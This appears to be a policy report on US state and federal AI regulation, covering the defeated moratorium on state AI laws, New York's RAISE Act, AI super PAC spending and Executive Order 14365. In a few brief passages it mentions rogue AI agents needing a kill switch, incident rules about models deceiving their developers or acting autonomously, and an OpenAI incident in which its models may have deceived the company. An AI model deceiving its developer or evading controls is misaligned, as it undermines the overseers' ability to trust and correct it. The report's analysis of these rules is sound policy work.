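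Both news accounts describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition under general California law, and neither reports a claim under SB 53. The choice makes sense if Bonta mainly wants to change how OpenAI tests its models. SB 53 would let him seek penalties of up to $1 million each for a false statement, a missing report or a failure to follow the company's own safety framework, but it contains no general duty to test models safely and does not let him seek a court order imposing one. Nuisance law can support such an order if he persuades a court that careless testing of AI models endangers the public. SB 1047 would have given him a statutory duty of reasonable care to start from, but he would still have had to connect an intrusion into one company to the far larger harms the bill was written to prevent.

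Newsom has signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents. SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have a working shutdown capability before they began training a covered model. California has also returned to outside audits in SB 813 and AB 1405.

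## The ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected

In May 2025, while SB 53 was still before the California legislature, Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in President Trump's main budget bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee published the text on May 11, according to Tech Policy Press (2025), and the House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Early on July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

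### What the ban covered

Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have barred states and local governments until 2035 from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws. The bill defined automated decision systems to include any process based on statistics or data analysis that produces a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision, so even an old-fashioned credit-scoring formula would probably have counted.

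The bill exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy. Such a law could impose requirements on AI only if federal law already imposed them, or if a general law applied them in the same way to comparable software without AI. A law had to meet all of these conditions, so, read literally, the exemption covered a general consumer protection law only if that law's main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy. A court might have avoided that result by holding that such a law doesn't "regulate" AI, but companies could have argued the point for years.

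House Republicans also exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties, a late change according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. SB 53 relies on civil penalties, so the ban would have stopped California from enforcing it. A version that allowed executives to be prosecuted could have survived. The exemption gave states a reason to write harsher laws, even though the bill was meant to lighten regulation.

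The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that the ban would have blocked at least 200 state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

### How the budget rules changed the text

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats, so they could pass one without Democratic votes. The Byrd Rule excludes provisions from these bills if they don't affect the budget or affect it only incidentally. The parliamentarian, who interprets the Senate's rules, advises on whether a provision complies.

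House Republicans placed the ban on enforcing state AI laws in a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems with commercial AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. The ban itself spent no federal money and had little to do with that funding. LawAI, a legal research group, judged the House version clearly incompatible with the reconciliation rules.

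Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) had $42.45 billion for extending internet access, and Cruz proposed to add $500 million. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive funding. In June, Parliamentarian Elizabeth MacDonough ruled that this version satisfied the Byrd Rule, which Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) described as a surprise.

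It was unclear how much money a state would lose by refusing. The final version of the condition applied to states that wanted a share of the new $500 million, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). But Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, concluded that a court would most likely read the text as covering all $42.45 billion. An even split among 50 states would give each $10 million of the new money, which California could easily give up to keep its AI laws, or about $850 million of the full sum, which few states could comfortably refuse. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Cruz of holding the $42 billion "hostage."

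Arnold and Bullock also noticed that the text seemed to let companies enforce the ban themselves. A developer could have asked a federal court to declare a state law unenforceable, or raised the moratorium as a defence when the state sued. In any state that took the money, the grant condition would then have worked much like the outright ban in the House bill. They thought Congress could fix this by making the loss of the new money the only penalty.

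### The compromise and the 99 to 1 vote

Cruz faced opposition within his own party. Senators Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson publicly opposed the moratorium, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had doubts about limiting state authority. Inside Global Tech reported that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the budget bill in May, vowed to oppose the ban. The bill had passed the House by one vote. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to remove the moratorium, and 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states signed a letter against it, according to MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025).

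Cruz negotiated a compromise with Blackburn at the end of June. The ban would last five years, and states could enforce general laws that addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Blackburn then withdrew her support because she worried that the compromise would still invalidate Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from unauthorised AI copies. The wording gave her reason to worry, since a rule against cloning voices without consent falls mainly on companies that make voice-cloning software, and they could have argued in court that the burden was disproportionate.

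Blackburn and Cantwell instead offered an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted it at 4:24 a.m. on July 1 (Senate Press Gallery, 2025), with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote against. Cruz voted to strike his own proposal (The Washington Times, 2025).

The margin overstates how strongly senators opposed the ban. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, they needed only four Republicans. Hawley, Johnson and Blackburn were three, and Axios (2025) reported that other Republicans were worried about their own states' AI laws or broadband grants. Once the ban looked likely to lose, a senator who voted to keep it would have gained nothing and might have had to explain that vote to parents and musicians at home. Cruz acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", as quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states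 that regulate AI shot down*. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also attributed the result to the way Republicans had drafted the ban to fit the budget rules.

Blackburn objected to removing state protections before federal ones existed, not to preemption itself. She said states should keep their powers "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's online safety and privacy. For Hawley and the Democrats, too, the vote shows only that they rejected this ban. Senators could have voted against it because they wanted states to regulate AI permanently, wanted a federal law first, or wanted to protect their states' broadband money.

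### The second attempt, in the defence bill

In November 2025 House Republican leaders planned to add preemption to the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Members are reluctant to vote this bill down, so it attracts proposals that might not pass alone. Trump supported the effort and complained on social media about a "patchwork" of state rules. MultiState expected the text to be narrower than the summer version, sparing more laws from Republican states and focusing on laws like California's SB 53, but the leaders had not published any wording.

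Republican governors objected again. Ron DeSantis of Florida called a moratorium a "subsidy to Big Tech", and Spencer Cox of Utah and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also criticised the plan. In early December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for the measure, and Congress passed the bill without it.

The defence bill was in one way a harder route than the budget bill because it needed 60 Senate votes. Even if every Republican had agreed, preemption would have needed seven Democrats, and a ban on state laws alone offered them little in return. A federal safety standard might have won some of them over, but Republican leaders had not proposed one. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tried to restrain state AI laws without new legislation.

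### Where the AI companies stood

Large technology companies had pushed for the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*. One of their main advocates on preemption was the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes. OpenAI had already asked for federal rules in place of state ones when it opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

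Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in a New York Times essay in June 2025. He argued that a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology changing so quickly, and that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He wanted Congress to require frontier developers to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. He also accepted that such a standard could replace state laws, so he disagreed with the rest of the industry mostly about what Congress should pass first. Anthropic already published its safety policy, so the rule he proposed would have required little change from the company, but publicly opposing a measure that the president's party was trying to pass carried more political risk.

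### The case for one national rule

CCIA made the most detailed economic case for preemption during the fight over the defence bill. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and 131 enacted. CCIA warned that each state could add two or three AI laws a year, each conflicting with another state's, until the national market broke up.

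The number of bills is a poor guide to the cost of complying with them. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, counted 136 AI-related laws enacted in 2025 and found that only 26 placed a mandate on private developers or deployers (businesses that use AI systems). The others mostly dealt with government use of AI, deepfakes, or matters such as school funding. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) found that 33 of the 276 state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 had rules specifically for developers or deployers, and those 33 came from 12 states.

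Frontier safety is an even smaller part. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) narrowed its analysis to 210 bills that could affect private companies. Of these, 2.9 percent dealt with frontier and foundation models, and 5.4 percent fell into a separate AI safety category. The 131 enacted laws that CCIA cites as evidence of the burden come from data last updated on July 10, 2025, more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53. The count therefore leaves out the most important frontier safety law of the year.

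A few laws can still be expensive. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in economic output under its broad 2024 AI law. That law mainly regulates AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. If accurate, the projection would be a good reason to change Colorado's law, but it provides very little evidence about the cost of publishing a frontier safety framework.

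State laws are hardest to follow when one state requires what another forbids. Different reporting deadlines are easier to handle, since a company can meet the shortest. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave an example from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also worried that states would define AI products differently. Both are problems for a company with a consumer chatbot. The frontier laws are more alike, since most use the same computation threshold.

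Supporters of preemption also disagree about what the states are doing wrong. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, complained that fifty states were going in fifty directions. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* warns that bad mandates spread from state to state. If states copy each other, companies may face more regulation, but similar laws will be easier to follow than fifty unrelated sets of rules.

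Schruers argued that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of a state. This is plausible for the laws on deployers, who faced 16 of MultiState's 26 mandates. A start-up selling hiring software in twenty states may need legal advice in each. The argument is weak against SB 53, which reserves its heavier duties for large companies. Congress could help the hiring start-up by preempting state rules on hiring software and leaving frontier safety to the states.

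**Interstate effects.** Republicans argue that California and Colorado can dictate a national standard if Congress doesn't act. For frontier models they are largely right, because a developer sells the same model across the country and has little reason to write one safety framework for California and another for Texas. But companies that follow California's rule everywhere no longer face a patchwork of state rules. The remaining complaint, that voters in other states had no say, is fair, and it is the best reason for Congress to write its own frontier safety law. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

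CCIA claims that preemption would help the United States beat China. For frontier AI, this depends on whether state laws delay the training or release of leading models. SB 53 doesn't require state approval for either, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the law's second month. One release can't show that the law caused no delay, but CCIA doesn't measure any. Its argument would be much stronger against a state that made developers wait for a licence.

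### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. Only $39 billion of this would come from lower spending. CCIA expects the government to pay professional-services contractors about $1.3 trillion over the decade, and reports that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive. It assumes, without giving evidence, that uniform rules would increase AI adoption by 20 percent. This would raise contractors' productivity by 3 percent (20 percent of 15 percent), saving the government $39 billion if competition made contractors pass on the savings, as CCIA assumes.

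The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. CCIA multiplied each year's added GDP by 17.3 percent, the share of GDP that the federal government usually collects in revenue, and added up the results for ten years.

The arithmetic is fine, but CCIA credits the entire gain to preemption, while Penn Wharton was estimating the effect of AI on the economy, not the effect of removing state laws. CCIA's calculation works only if AI would add nothing to GDP over the decade without preemption, yet CCIA itself claims only that state rules would push most of the benefits beyond 2035. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion. If state laws barely affected adoption, it would be close to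 zero. CCIA calls its estimate conservative because Penn Wharton's forecast is lower than those of Goldman Sachs and McKinsey, but a lower forecast for AI doesn't resolve how much of the gain would be due to preemption.

### The case for state action

State officials' strongest objection was that Congress would freeze their powers without setting federal rules in return. Ceiling preemption, described earlier, at least requires companies to meet a federal standard. The moratorium would have left frontier developers with no legal duty to publish their safety frameworks, follow them or report incidents, unless a general law that the courts let stand imposed one.

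Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed his state's AI law and later wanted it changed, generally supported the moratorium, saying that it would "give Congress a chance" to find a solution for all 50 states. But a pause could just as easily make Congress slower. Companies worried about conflicting state laws have a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for one rule, and ten years without state enforcement would remove much of that reason.

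Fiefia defends state laws as experiments in "laboratories of democracy" that Congress can learn from. He criticised even a 2026 proposal for three years of preemption, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The laboratory argument works well for school chatbots or medical AI, where one state can restrict a product and compare the results with its neighbours. It works less well for frontier safety because the same few models are available everywhere. If California's rules prevent a disaster, Texas benefits too, so comparing the two states won't show that the rules worked. States can still learn whether the procedures work, for example whether companies file useful incident reports and whether a regulator can understand them.

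Republican states have also actively regulated AI, which helps explain why Republican governors resisted a federal ban. In CCIA's table, Texas had enacted 12 AI laws by July 2025 and Utah and North Dakota 10 each, compared with 5 in New York and 3 in California. By July 2026, 61 percent of states under full Republican control had enacted AI laws that year, compared with 69 percent of those under full Democratic control, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

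Some opponents of the moratorium would accept a strong enough national law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the best state protections and then let courts resolve any direct conflicts. Schruers said in December 2026 that the industry wanted a consistent national approach and that preemption "for its own sake" was not his objective. Butler did not expect a federal AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that there would be a comprehensive one. If the House's ban had become law in July 2025, it would have been in force for 17 months by December 2026, with more than eight years left.

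## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign money around it

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025, while the US Senate was debating whether to stop states from enforcing such laws. The bill resembled SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it in 2026 using SB 53 as a model. By then the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, Alex Bores, was running for Congress, and a political group funded by AI investors and the president of OpenAI was paying for advertisements against him.

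### From the June bill to the final law

The bill that lawmakers passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. It barred them from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by certain weapons or by a model committing a serious crime on its own. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for development and testing, so the ban would have covered a company that used a dangerous model only in-house for ordinary work.

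A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will change it in the next session with a "chapter amendment". In early December, Hochul sent lawmakers a replacement text that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In her signing memorandum, she complained that the June bill would have imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Bores and his Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, negotiated for about ten days and won back some provisions. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026.

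| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law | Same as SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Yes |
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | Yes |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | No, SB 53 normally allows 15 days |
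| Reportable incidents without injury | Unrequested autonomous behaviour, stolen weights, failed controls or unauthorised use, if they show increased risk | A model deceiving its developer, if this shows increased risk | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Only for a first violation |
| Court orders against violations | Available | Not provided | Yes |
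| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office with power to write rules | No |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 | No, SB 53 began a year earlier |

A start-up that spends $1 billion of its investors' money on training but earns only $100 million a year would have had to meet every requirement of the June bill. Under the final law's new coverage test, as under SB 53, it has only the lighter duties, with no civil penalties for breaking them. Route Fifty notes that the June test would also have covered Chinese companies, which tend to have lower revenues.

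The sponsors' most visible win was the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The 72 hours begin when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until it has finished investigating to report it. But the final law adopted SB 53's much shorter list of incidents, so developers will have to report fewer events.

OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the list matters. The June bill's list, like SB 1047's, fits that incident better than SB 53's does. If Hochul had signed the bill unchanged on the same day, it would have taken effect in mid-March. The final law was not yet in force in July, and even if it had been, New York would have faced the same question as California about whether the models had deceived OpenAI.

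Lawyers and lawmakers disagree about how much the safety frameworks required by New York and California differ. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. The sponsors point out that New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Even this small difference in wording could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguous. A New York prosecutor could argue that an ambiguous passage isn't detailed enough.

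The new office, inside the Department of Financial Services, is a bigger departure from California. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A private company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The amendment gives the office no power to reject a model, so this is registration rather than licensing. But the office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more information without passing another law, with the amount depending on who runs the office.

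New York's law is weaker than California's in that it has no whistleblower protections of its own. It also doesn't require an outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit among the law's requirements, but neither the June bill nor the amendment contains one.

### What the companies said before and after the rewrite

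As soon as the bill passed, trade groups began asking Hochul to veto it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, claimed the bill would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. CCIA also asked for a veto. The AI Alliance, which campaigns for open-source AI, warned that the bill would threaten open source in the state. Bores claimed that representatives of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, were calling New York's members of Congress to get them to criticise the bill.

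TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported that Anthropic took no official position when the bill passed, but the company's co-founder Jack Clark criticised it publicly. He thought the definition of a safety incident was too broad and the 72-hour reporting deadline too short, and he worried that multimillion-dollar fines could hurt smaller companies. Bores answered that financial companies already report cyber incidents within 72 hours. He also had the stronger argument about small companies, because every duty in the bill fell on developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation. Some of those developers may be smaller than Google, but they are not typical start-ups.

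Lobbying continued into the autumn. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The American Prospect reported that Tech:NYC, a trade group, and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had opposed the bill for months, held fundraisers for Hochul. By December, AI companies and start-ups were asking for a law closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Hochul could grant that request more easily than a veto because she could still say she had signed an AI safety law.

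The industry's response was warmer after Hochul signed the bill. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, still preferred a federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction" (quoted in Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Anthropic also expressed support, and both companies said it was good for two large states to have similar laws. Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul and praised the law's alignment with California's.

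The companies therefore publicly supported the act after it was weakened. The evidence that they did so because it was weakened is strongest for Tech:NYC, which had asked for a law more like SB 53 and praised the result when it got one. The evidence is also fairly strong for Anthropic, since the amendment addressed two of Clark's complaints by shortening the list of incidents and cutting the maximum fines by 90 percent. But the amendment kept the 72-hour deadline, so that objection can't have been decisive.

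OpenAI is harder to judge because it doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the June bill. It explained its later support by the similarity between the two states' laws. The law's content probably mattered too, though this is an inference from OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in California.

It is also unclear how much the lobbying changed Hochul's mind. She had her own reasons to copy a law that another Democratic governor had already signed, and eight days before she acted, Trump had ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the details of chapter amendment negotiations are not publicly disclosed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which changes a company asked for and which Hochul wanted anyway.

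### How the AI super PACs work

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend them on advertising for or against candidates. It cannot give money to a candidate or coordinate its advertising with one. An individual can give a congressional candidate only a few thousand dollars per election, but a wealthy donor can spend thousands of times more on the same race through a super PAC. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but they can accept money from nonprofit groups that don't disclose their own donors.

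Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of building a very large fund, supporting friendly candidates in both parties and making an example of a few opponents. Its main super PAC funds two others, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and a nonprofit arm can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Leading the Future (2025) said it would support candidates who favour a "consistent national regulatory framework for AI".

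The group said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's FEC filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. The rest may have gone to other parts of the network or been pledged but not yet paid. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so their donations are not evidence of OpenAI's official position, although it would be strange for its president to fund a policy the company strongly opposed. Greg Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September 2026, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

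The opposing network, Public First, was founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, to support candidates who want to regulate AI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, part of that network. It must have given more later, because Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the $80 million the group raised came from Anthropic. This shows that Anthropic was willing to spend company money to improve the prospects for regulation, but the candidates it helped could also support rules that suit Anthropic better than its competitors.

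Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reported that Meta set up its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to oppose state AI regulation. Elon Musk spent far more than any of these groups, more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, for reasons that went well beyond AI.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future announced its first advertisements against Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, on December 10, 2025, while Hochul was still deciding what to sign. She sent back her rewrite of the bill that same week. In the ads, the group claimed that the act would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs", according to Axios. But the bill covered only a handful of companies, and it is hard to see how writing safety protocols would cost New York many jobs.

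Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where winning the primary nearly guarantees the seat. Think Big spent more than $8 million against him, according to FEC records that Scripps News reviewed. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reported that Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on another candidate, Micah Lasher. These sums come to more than $33 million, but Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* puts all super PAC spending on the race at $27 million. The counts must differ in what they include.

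Lasher won on June 23, 2026, with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his loss. There is little evidence that Leading the Future decided the race, though it may have, given the narrow margin. The AI money supporting Bores was nearly double the AI money opposing him. Lasher also had the support of Hochul, whose policy director he had been, and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. Much of the campaign was about Israel. Jewish Insider suggests that the AI spending helped Bores by raising his profile as a leading advocate of regulation.

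The defeat could still discourage legislators in other states from proposing frontier safety bills, regardless of why Bores lost, because they know that a group with a very large budget will pay to oppose the author of such a bill. They could also notice that writing the bill brought Bores $15 million of support.

### The November 2026 results

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the totals. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races. Leading the Future's much higher win rate doesn't show that it changed more results, because it supported many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had little record on AI. Donating to candidates who would have won anyway may still gain a group access to them, which could be worth the money.

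Its record in difficult races was poor. American Mission and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Two Republican House candidates whom American Mission supported with more than $500,000, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

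Public First's best-known winners, both elected to the House, were Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. But an affiliated committee supported several Republicans who lost, and Public First's Democratic candidates did better than its Republican ones in a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere. Guardrails Alliance, another group that wants stricter rules, spent more than $1 million against Flint and Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, both of whom lost. The national swing to the Democrats could explain Flint's defeat even if AI policy played no part.

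Both networks had mostly stayed out of competitive general elections. The Intercept's analysis of FEC records, summarised by HR NEWS, found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending on contested general-election races. The Intercept concluded that the industry pulled back once it saw how unpopular AI and data centres had become. Leading the Future preferred primaries because it thought money there did more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. Both explanations could be true. Nearly 30 percent of Leading the Future's $27.4 million in primary spending went on defeating Bores.

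These results provide little evidence about what voters think of AI rules. Voters in South Carolina were choosing between a Republican and a Democrat, with control of Congress at stake. Even the advertising often avoided AI. Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, didn't mention it directly. The wins by Wiener and Rutinel do show that a politician can write a state AI law and still win an election.

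Polls measure opinion on AI more directly. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Sources disagree on how much this affected their votes. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 percent called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their decision, while HR NEWS reports that voters do not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Differences in the questions could explain part of the gap, since people may call an issue important when asked about it alone and still rank it below the cost of living. The 56 percent also includes people worried about data centres, for example because of electricity bills, who may have no opinion on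 whether OpenAI should report an incident within 72 hours.

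## The 2025 executive order against state AI laws, and what happened in Utah and Colorado

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, after two attempts to override state AI laws failed in Congress. He told four federal agencies to use their existing powers to challenge, discourage or override these laws. By December 2026, no court was known to have struck down a state AI law as a result, and no state was known to have lost money. But during that year, Utah's legislature dropped a frontier safety bill after the White House objected to it, and Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination while xAI and the Justice Department were suing to block it.

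### What Trump told the agencies to do

In the order, Trump made three complaints about state AI laws. He said that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. He singled out only Colorado's law. He did not mention catastrophic risk, safety frameworks or SB 53, which was due to take effect three weeks later.

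| Instrument | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Apparently still unpublished |
| Notice barring the listed states from some federal broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Not issued; the money is on hold for every state |
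| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1; not final |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not yet due, because there is no list |
| Recommendation to Congress for a law overriding the states | None | Published March 20, 2026 |

Trump also said the recommended federal law should leave some subjects to the states: child safety, data centres, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation, so the Justice Department can still challenge a state's child safety law, and the Commerce Department can still list one as onerous.

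### The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force in an internal memo one day before the deadline. Its members come from the department's senior offices, and it consults the White House about which laws to challenge, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. WLF (2026), a legal foundation that favours free markets, noted in June that creating the task force was the only agency assignment finished on time.

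The task force cannot cancel a state law itself and has to persuade a judge to strike it down. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) compares the task force's mission with federal control of airline prices and car emissions. In those industries, Congress passed statutes displacing state rules that judges could apply. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI, so the task force has to build its cases on the Constitution and on federal rules written for other purposes.

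Bondi's memo allows three kinds of legal argument, and none is easy to use against a law like SB 53. The first is that the state interferes with interstate commerce, since California's rules affect developers everywhere. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. The justices refused to strike down a state law merely because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. The Justice Department would have to show that the law's burden clearly outweighs its benefit, which is difficult when the burden is mostly writing and publishing documents that the leading companies already wrote.

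The second argument is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law, but there are hardly any federal regulations on frontier safety for SB 53 to conflict with. The most likely source of conflict would have been the Biden administration's reporting rule, which was abandoned.

The third is a catch-all for laws that are "otherwise unlawful". It includes the First Amendment objection to compelled speech, which is probably the most serious threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But the right not to speak belongs to the developers, so the Justice Department would have to explain why it can assert that right for them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly supported New York's law, so neither is an obvious plaintiff. A developer less supportive of these laws, such as xAI, could still sue.

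Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW that without Congress the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws. That is too broad if he meant that the Justice Department can never sue a state, since it sued Arizona over immigration and won most of the case in 2012. But that suit relied on federal immigration statutes, and Weiser is right that a president's dislike of a state law is not legal grounds to challenge it.

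The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or any other frontier safety law by December 2026. It is known to have joined or supported two cases, both of which xAI had already started. One was the Colorado case. The other was xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of people. The department filed a statement supporting that challenge in August, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement gives the judge the government's view without making it a party to the case.

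In November the department set up another AI task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against people who misuse AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### The list of "onerous" laws and the broadband money

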